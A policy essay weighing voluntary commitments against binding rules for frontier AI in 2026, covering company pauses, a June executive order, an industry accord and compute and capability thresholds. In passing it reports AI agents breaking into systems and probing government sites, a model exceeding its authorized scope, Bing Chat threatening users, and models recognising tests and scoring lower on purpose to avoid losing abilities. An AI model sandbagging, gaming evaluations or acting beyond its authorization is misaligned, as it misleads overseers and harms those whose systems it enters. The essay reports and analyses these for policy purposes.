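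In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Still, he credits the policy with modestly strengthening safeguards, getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and giving California and New York something to put into law.

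Anthropic also kept some of its promises. The new policy requires it to publish a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters on biological and chemical weapons, at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that in the same year it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a threshold more accurate or just easier to comply with, and under a voluntary framework the company decides which updates to make.

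Other companies have a mixed record too. In July 2023 seven leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and transparency, and more companies joined later. In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 of the signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could score zero because it had done nothing or because it had kept its precautions secret, which is often sensible in security. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how well companies guard their weights.

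Trump's election victory in 2024 also tested these commitments. That November, for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would stand by their pledges, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment does not break a pledge, but a company bound by a statute would not have had a choice about standing by it.

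The Seoul commitments of 2024 include a promise much like the one Anthropic withdrew. The signatories, including Anthropic, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers paused work in 2026, though in the simple game none ever would. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

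Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The next day, AP quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "pacing our progress" sometimes includes not training a model. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier.

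These decisions were probably expensive, and no court or agency ordered them. They show that companies sometimes restrain themselves. But the third premise is about what companies would do without binding rules, and by August the developers had good reason to expect such rules. Their agents had attacked real organisations, the public knew about it, and members of Congress were proposing mandatory safeguards. The government had also shown that it could act without a new law when it suspended access to two Anthropic models in June. In terms of the game, racing now carried an expected penalty. If that is why the companies stopped, the threat of regulation deserves part of the credit.

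A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own systems, which gave it good reason to stop and fix the problem even if no politician had noticed. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because the incidents and the political pressure came at the same time.

In late May, before the break-in, the public knew nothing of the warning signs, and OpenAI let the hacking tests resume. After the attack became public, the company paused training. Publicity was not the only difference, since the leaders had not understood the earlier warning and the later harm was much greater. But a voluntary system has to cope with misunderstanding as well as greed, and in this case it failed to do so when it could have prevented the attack.

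OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company acted on its own test results before customers had the model. But that decision, like Anthropic's in November, stopped only a release. A company that postpones a release can still run the model internally, and the model behind the July attack was an internal one.

### The executive order of June 2

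Trump signed an AI executive order on June 2, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical one it had ready in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order is still cautious, although *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects government networks, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government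 access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to let defenders of critical infrastructure use the model early.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that provides access for two days still complies. The order gives the government no power to delay a release if the tests go badly, and it states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The classified test covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at attacking networks. Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can find software flaws and distribute fixes. This could reduce the harm from models that can hack, whether or not their developers cooperate.

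The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order also has no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Both changes are compatible with a voluntary system.

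### The accord and its deadlines

In the September accord, six executives promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text, including the signatories' statement that they are committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

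The accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

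On December 3 officials and the companies set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Still, dated promises are much easier to check than promises of "robust" controls. By February, outsiders can ask each company whom it hired and whether its committee met.

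### Speed and cooperation against enforcement

Defenders of the voluntary route can point to its speed. The administration and the leading companies agreed on a review framework about nine weeks after the June order, and the accord's first deadline comes three months after the signing. By comparison, New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but it takes effect only in January 2027. A company can also replace an outdated test within days, while a legislature might need another year to amend one written into statute.

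Voluntary commitments may also make cooperation easier. A developer has a reason to show officials as little as possible if they can block its product, and may volunteer more if it risks nothing by asking for help. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of review. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California quoted by AP, sees it as a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need, including freedom to find better safety methods.

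These are good reasons to start with voluntary measures, but weaker reasons to rely on them permanently. The Biden administration also presented its commitments as temporary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action". According to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the original July document announced plans for bipartisan legislation. Three years later, the signatories of a new voluntary accord wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

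Some critics reject voluntary commitments altogether. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, worries that the companies' intentions may not match the public interest, and that hacking incidents will have worse consequences as the models improve. Smaller developers, Nolan reported, are unhappy that the government has kept the August framework private.

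The critics' best argument is about reliability, and it holds even if every company is honest. Suppose each of the six signatories has a 90% chance of keeping its promises in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all six do so is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If a law raised each company's chance to 98%, the chance for all six would be about 89%. A system in which most companies behave well most of the time would be good enough for many products, but not for a harm that a single company could cause and nobody could undo. The third premise is therefore well supported for the gravest risks, while for smaller ones the record of 2026 is a reasonable defence of voluntary measures.

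The signatories say they would take these steps anyway, which also weakens one objection to making the steps binding. If they mean it, a law requiring the same four layers would impose little on them beyond paperwork and some loss of flexibility. It would mainly affect any signatory that changed its mind and developers that never signed.

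## How much evidence is needed before rules become binding?

The fourth premise is that binding rules would reduce the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. Governments have to judge this with little evidence. If they act too early, people lose some of the benefits of AI and the rules may target the wrong danger, but if they wait too long, they may face harm that nobody can undo.

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to avoid regulating either too early or too late. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred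 roads. A strict law against dust would not have addressed crashes or exhaust fumes.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so governments can still regulate them fairly easily. But a law written now could repeat the commission's mistake of focusing on a minor problem. The classified test under the June order covers only hacking, for example, and nobody can be sure yet whether that is the main danger. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

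### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a rule for acting under uncertainty, the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which a United Nations conference adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

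The weak form rules out only one excuse for delay, so a government that follows it can still ask whether a measure is worth its cost. The strong form would go much further by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which is close to what Kevin Hassett suggested after the Mythos release. Developers would struggle to do this for any powerful model, because tests can reveal dangerous abilities but can't prove that a model has none.

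The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. For example, it would prohibit releasing a model that is good at hacking, because the model might help criminals break into hospital systems. It would also prohibit withholding the model, because hospitals might be left with security flaws that it would have found.

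Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm that rules can cause because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack by AI agents is much easier to picture than a patient who died because a rule delayed the discovery of a drug by a year. This bias can also favour inaction, since people have no memory of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

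Every option carries some risk, but the risks may be very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that replacing offshore oil with nuclear power would bring its own risks, while saving energy would bring almost none. Similarly, a rule that developers must properly isolate their hacking tests would cost money, but it is hard to see what disaster it could cause.

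Sunstein later defended two narrower principles. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and partly because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) advises regulators who don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm to buy an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. To apply either principle, a government still has to decide how much to pay.

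### How large the risk would have to be

A rule that costs 20 billion dollars a year is worth having if it reduces the expected yearly loss by more than that. The table shows how much such a rule would have to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe to break even.

| Size of the loss | Cut in the yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100 billion dollars | 20 percentage points |
| 1 trillion dollars | 2 percentage points |
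| 10 trillion dollars | 0.2 percentage points |
| 100 trillion dollars | 0.02 percentage points |

Suppose two officials agree that the possible loss is 10 trillion dollars. One thinks the chance is 0.1% a year. On this view even a perfect rule would save only 10 billion dollars a year, which doesn't justify its cost of 20 billion. The other thinks the chance is 1% a year and that the rule would prevent a third of such catastrophes. It would then save about 33 billion dollars a year, and the government should adopt it.

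Experience will not settle this argument soon. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the first official is right and about 90% if the second is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after ten such years, give the first only a 52% chance of being right. It would take about 250 such years for that person to think the first official ten times as likely to be right as the second.

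Near misses and experiments provide evidence faster, but most of them measure what models can do. Officials also need to know how often somebody would use that ability to cause a catastrophe and how often the rule would stop it, and nobody can measure either well. The calculation is also easy to abuse. If someone claims the loss could reach 1,000 trillion dollars, the rule needs to cut the risk by only 0.002 percentage points to justify its cost, and nobody could distinguish an effect that small from zero.

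The calculation is more useful for comparing rules. To be worthwhile, a rule that costs $1 billion a year needs only a twentieth of the benefit that a $20 billion rule needs. So a single standard of evidence for all binding rules makes little sense. Evidence far too weak to justify banning a model can be enough to justify requiring developers to report accidents.

### What waiting is worth

A government can also wait to learn more before deciding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and everyone will know in a year whether it is. If it is real, it would do $100 billion of damage a year without a rule. The rule would cost $20 billion a year and prevent all of that damage. The government considers the next ten years.

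Suppose first that the damage stops as soon as the rule takes effect. A government that waits a year has a 90% chance of paying nothing. If the danger is real, it suffers 100 billion dollars of damage in the first year and then pays 180 billion for nine years of the rule. The expected cost of waiting is 10% of 280 billion, or 28 billion. A government that acts now pays 20 billion for the first year whatever happens, and has a 10% chance of paying another 180 billion. Its expected cost is 38 billion, so waiting is better.

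If the harm is irreversible, one year without the rule lets the damage start, and it then continues for all ten years whatever the government does. The expected cost of waiting rises to 10% of $1,000 billion, or $100 billion, while the expected cost of acting is still $38 billion. The table shows the expected cost in each case, in billions of dollars, and includes the case where the government acts now but can't repeal the rule.

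| | Damage stops when the rule takes effect | Damage continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then decide | 28 | 100 |
| Act now, review after a year | 38 | 38 |
| Act now, with no way to repeal | 200 | 200 |

With these numbers, acting now and reviewing later is better than waiting if the chance that the danger is real is above 20% when the harm is reversible, or above about 2.4% when it is irreversible. If the government can't repeal the rule, the threshold for irreversible harm also rises to 20%. An irreversible law can therefore be a serious mistake too, as Collingridge's advice would suggest.

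In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein distinguishes this loss of flexibility from a second kind of irreversibility, the loss of something unique. The calculation counts only the loss of flexibility, so someone who thinks no amount of money could make up for certain losses will want to act at even lower probabilities.

The calculation also assumes that the government will learn the truth within a year. If it learns nothing in that time, it has taken the risk for no benefit. So the case for waiting depends on whether somebody is collecting the evidence.

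### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which recommends no particular policy. It finds that evidence is now robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For others, especially those from future models, the evidence comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The report includes research published before December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos or the July break-in.

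Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

Some politicians want proof of harm before rules become binding. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding such evidence too strictly leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court might later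 see the documents. And when a disaster is the first of its kind, there are no earlier cases to use as evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with those the tobacco industry used to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more research. But by the mid-1960s the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The evidence for the worst risks from AI is thin, and someone who says so may be describing it accurately rather than trying to delay regulation.

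More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers carry out their work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report accidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures that would do this, including risk assessments by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers.

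This brings Casper and colleagues fairly close to people they criticise, including Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose 2024 article asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only before "highly committal" policies. The same article called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in them. A duty to report accidents commits a government to very little, so it could meet even a demanding standard of evidence.

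Governments can also remove obstacles to research. People who study how criminals might misuse a model often have to get round its safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A law could protect researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose flaws responsibly.

Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised many of the measures. That is plausible for registration, which at worst would probably make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments cost more and can delay a release. If the law also forbids release until the assessor is satisfied, the rule has become substantive and needs stronger evidence.

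### Losing the ability to act later

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett gives another reason not to wait. He examines whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

Barnett considers an agreement to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. It would work only if governments could find the large groups of chips that such runs need. Most of the world's AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed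 falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take ten chips after a little over six years at the lower rate, or less than two years at the higher one.

A dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, and the weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still recover from problems such as AI companies having too much political influence.

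Barnett expects no reliable warning before the point of no return and recommends acting early. The proposed steps include keeping track of chips, developing ways to monitor their use, and requiring developers to report capabilities and accidents. These steps would not halt AI development. They resemble the measures Sunstein advises regulators to take to keep their options open.

However, Barnett calls the burdens of the proposals relatively small without estimating them, and some of the proposals are intrusive. Under one, chips would work only if they constantly reported their location. Another would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so they would have to rent computing power from large companies instead. A government could also misuse the power to monitor computing. The paper makes a good case for keeping track of chips and capabilities while that is still fairly easy, but each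 measure's benefits still have to justify its burdens.

### Slower innovation and outdated rules

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) thinks governments usually overreact to new technology. Dickinson traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Laws made too early can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies. Changing a regulation may also be so slow and legally risky that agencies leave it in place after it is outdated. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, which already covers fraud, broken contracts and careless harm, and let judges adapt it case by case.

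Delay could be expensive. If each year's new models brought 240 billion dollars of benefits in their first twelve months, a rule that delayed all of them by one month would cost 20 billion dollars a year, not counting the cost of testing. A duty to report accidents after release would not delay them.

Past overreaction is a reason to distrust the first bill that follows a scare, but it doesn't show what a particular rule would cost. General law also relies largely on lawsuits, which work badly for catastrophes and for attacks that nobody can trace.

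Legislatures can reduce the danger of outdated rules with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. But legislators may renew a law without much thought. In 2006, Congress made permanent most of the surveillance powers that were due to expire under the Patriot Act of 2001.

Rules can also set out in advance how they will change. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Fabio Correa Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies review their controls every three or six months and agree on triggers, such as a new capability or a pattern of accidents, that would automatically tighten the controls. People can agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about whether it will arrive. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and the triggers would depend on tests that models may be able to recognise as tests.

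### Small firms and open models

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion, but half from one that brings in $10 million. The effects of such costs can be serious. The economist Joel Waldfogel and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store and halved the entry of new ones.

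That law applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas a frontier AI law could cover only a few developers and exempt everyone below a threshold of size or computing power. Such an exemption would answer most of the objection on behalf of small firms, although a start-up could still be affected if the models it buys became more expensive or arrived later.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to regulate. Bengio and colleagues say these models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. But developers can't recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Requiring every developer to monitor its users would in effect ban open release, while exempting open models completely would leave out the models whose release is hardest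 to reverse. A narrower rule could leave most open models alone and require extra testing before release only for the few near the frontier, where a mistake would be permanent.

### Losing ground to China

Trump's objection about China applies to some rules much more than others. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A rule that holds each finished model back for a month of testing, while the company trains the next one, would shorten the lead in public releases by only one month. A rule that adds a month to the development of each generation would shorten the lead by another month every time. With two generations a year, it would erase the lead in three years if Chinese developers kept their pace. A requirement to guard model weights against theft could help the United States keep its lead.

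China also regulates its own developers. When Casper and colleagues compared countries on 15 measures in February 2025, China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated media and generative AI services. They counted three measures as fully in place there: model registration, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. China had partial versions of several others, including risk assessments and security measures, but no duty to report serious incidents. The EU had nine measures fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. The comparison predates California's and New York's frontier AI laws, and China's rules may also have changed since.

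A country can have binding AI rules and still be a serious competitor, as China is. But much of China's regulation controls what the public sees and reads, so we can learn little from it about how much a strict safety rule would slow a frontier developer.

Barnett largely agrees with Trump about the competition when it comes to lasting restrictions on development itself, and thinks such restrictions would need an agreement that each side could verify. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Until something similar exists for AI, the argument about China is a serious reason not to impose a long halt on American developers alone. It is a weak argument against requiring them to report accidents or secure a test system, which would delay them little, if at all.

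## How a law decides which AI is powerful enough to regulate

Even a law that imposes only a light duty, such as reporting accidents, must define who has to comply. If a statute applied to "developers of powerful AI" without defining the term, a start-up with a customer-service chatbot could not tell whether it was covered. A company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos could argue in court that its model was not especially powerful compared with its rivals' latest. Road law has a similar problem with dangerous driving and partly solves it with speed limits. Speed is an imperfect measure of danger, but drivers can read it off a dial and the police can prove it.

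AI laws and proposals mostly use four proxies for how powerful an AI is: training compute, tested capability, the size of the company and the number of users. A threshold on any of them can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

### Counting operations

Most frontier AI laws start with training compute. The usual estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs:

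6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's main threshold is 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and California's is 10^26. This model is at more than three times the European threshold but only about a third of California's. CSIS reports that the EU also imposes some basic duties, such as technical documentation, at 10^23. New York's final law uses 10^26, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

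Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can calculate how much it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the model above would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 104 days. An inspector could check the company's claim against its chip orders and cloud bills. Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look.

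The figure is hard to dispute with access to the company's records, but outsiders have to estimate it. In May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Mythos, the model that alarmed the White House, was not among the three. It may have needed less compute, or outsiders may have known too little about it to estimate the figure. Either way, a regulator who relied on public figures would have missed it.

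### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), her reasons were that the relationship between training compute and risk keeps changing and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

Better training methods are one reason a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models over time. Suppose they cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If the requirement fell sixfold a year, this would take about 1.3 years, and at sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett cites, less than seven months. A dangerous ability that today takes just over California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore be achievable below it almost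 immediately, and below the European threshold of 10^25 within about two years.

Developers keep spending more on their largest models, so more models cross the threshold. JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary, cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while also covering developers who aren't among the leaders.

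Legislators have to decide whether the threshold should keep covering the same dangerous ability, which would mean lowering it over time, or only the leading models, which would mean raising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed number by defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition doesn't need updating, but models drop out of it without becoming any less capable. Mythos Preview will still be able to take over a weakly defended network when the best models are two years ahead of it. Releasing its developer from the rules then makes sense only if defences have improved enough.

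### Small models and long answers

Distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs, makes the count of training operations less informative about capability. The 400-billion-parameter model could generate training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model on 2 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth of what the large one needed. The small model would probably be less capable, but by much less than the difference in operations could suggest. A law could also count the large model's operations, but a company that trained on a competitor's outputs might not know that number.

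An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators dropped the clause, and CSIS points out that it could have missed equally powerful small models made by some other technique. Michigan's pending bill covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks this could be aimed at models like the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train but followed hundreds of experiments.

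Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason longer or try a problem many times. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens. A thousand attempts of that length would take 8 × 10^20, about 45,000 times less than training did, and none of it counts towards the threshold. Ansari illustrates the problem with hypothetical figures, in which an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass would take perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more computation at run time.

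Other ways to stay under the threshold include fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a particular purpose) and reusing parts of one. The FRONTIER Act would address some of these by counting major updates together with the original training run, according to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker.

Ansari found that the main existing compute thresholds place no duties on inference, which means running a finished model. Ansari also reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology already exists for 15, assuming the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate against a company backed by a capable state, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the controls built into it. These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

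A threshold for inference would also be harder to administer. A regulator can count a few enormous training runs, but customers send models vast numbers of requests, and monitoring those requests could reveal what people use AI for. Ansari would therefore keep training compute as a first screen and add rules for inference.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is the best measure in principle because it covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, however its developer built it. Better training methods do not make the threshold obsolete, and it applies to small distilled models as well as huge ones.

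Powerful AI is difficult to define in law. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of "superintelligence". Crowell & Moring reports that the bill defines this by several abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got into secured systems, so the bill's reach depends on whether a model has to meet one criterion or all of them. It also depends on how much faster AI research has to go before it counts as sped up.

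The law or the regulator must also specify how to test models. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes a simulated attack at least once. The AI Security Institute gave models ten attempts at its simulated company network. The table shows how often a model capable of the attack would fail every attempt, and so not be covered by the rule, if each attempt is independent.

| True success rate | Fails all 10 attempts | Fails all 100 attempts |
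|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | almost never |
| 10% | 35% | almost never |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |

Whoever chooses how many attempts a model gets in testing partly decides which models the law covers. The choice of tools and instructions also matters, because a model tested with poor software may fail at a task that an attacker with better software could get it to do.

Models can distort the test result. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, which matters because they can behave differently when they do. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed several models a document saying that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Some of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored lower. A legal threshold could create a similar situation, since statutes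 are public and their text is likely to end up in the training data of later models.

Developers run many of the tests themselves, and a company that crosses a legal threshold has to pay for the duties that follow. It could stay below the threshold without lying, by testing with fewer attempts or weaker tools. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. There is some evidence that AI companies will report high scores, since OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. But it did so under its own policy, where no regulator would have fined it.

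Finally, a capability test comes late in development. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can test the finished model only after training, when the model may already be running inside the company.

### The classified threshold in the June order

Trump's June executive order uses a classified hacking test as a capability threshold, but the White House text contains no number or list of abilities. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, so the director in effect decides which models are covered.

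The framework that officials then wrote has not made this clearer. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers as an unknown. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relayed a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. If that is right, the government is also using the developer's nationality and the product's price as criteria, and a cheap model that is good at hacking could escape review.

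Some secrecy makes sense because a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that smaller AI companies and outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

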